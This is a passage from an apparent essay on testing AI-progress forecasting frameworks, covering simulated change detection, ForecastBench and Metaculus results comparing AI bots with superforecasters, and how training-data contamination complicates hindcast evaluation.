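In a simpler experiment, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores in which the pace of AI progress suddenly doubled, and measured how long their method took to detect the change. With moderate noise, it took two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A scorer who changed the weights whenever the method detected an acceleration would often be reacting to noise.

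Surveys and forecasting platforms don't generate histories, so researchers would have to replace them with a rule for how much the median forecast changes after each surprise. They could base the rule on the panel's repeated questions, but it would be crude. As in climate science, good results would only weakly support using the weights on real forecasts. Bad results would be more informative, since weights that fail even when one of the frameworks is exactly right are unlikely to work when all of them are wrong.

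### Automated forecasters

AI programs could build a record much faster than a panel, and they now forecast well enough to make this worth trying. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions generated from data, such as economic statistics, and questions taken from forecasting platforms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on platform questions. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to adjust for differences in the questions.

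A direct contest gave a similar result. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, down from about 20 a year earlier. A lead of 1.25 means they gave about 1.3% more probability to what happened than the bots (for example, 50.6% instead of 50%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

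In the full tournament, bots answered 297 scored questions in about four months. Someone could test AI forecasting frameworks the same way, by instructing one bot to extend trends, another to reason from computing power, and another to rely on historical frequencies. Each bot would answer every question on the same day, which would solve the problem of frameworks answering different questions. A bot could also apply a framework more consistently than people who revise their methods every few months.

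But the scores would partly measure the language model running the program. Metaculus gave many models the same instructions and got very different results. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question with extra reasoning and 4.6 without it. To separate the framework's effect from the model's, researchers would have to run every framework on each of several models and compare only scores from the same model. They would also need to check that the program was following its framework and not just producing the forecast the model would have made without it.

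Instructions can also favour one view of the world. Metaculus told its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That was sensible advice for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved to "no", but it could make forecasts about AI less accurate if progress speeds up.

Running these programs on thousands of old questions would make the record longer, but a language model may have learned the answers in training. A common check is to compare its scores on events before and after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, so none could have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older of these questions, a pattern that normally suggests memorisation. They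 probably did better because they knew more about the period just before their data ended.

Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden drop in accuracy where the training data end, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. These methods can make some hindcasts usable. But a model whose training data ended in 2021 would forecast poorly by today's standards, and a recent one can be safely tested only on recent events.

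Live forecasts avoid this problem. At the tournament's pace, programs could answer about 900 questions a year. If all the questions were about AI and had an average correlation of 0.1 with each other, they would provide only about as much information as ten independent questions.
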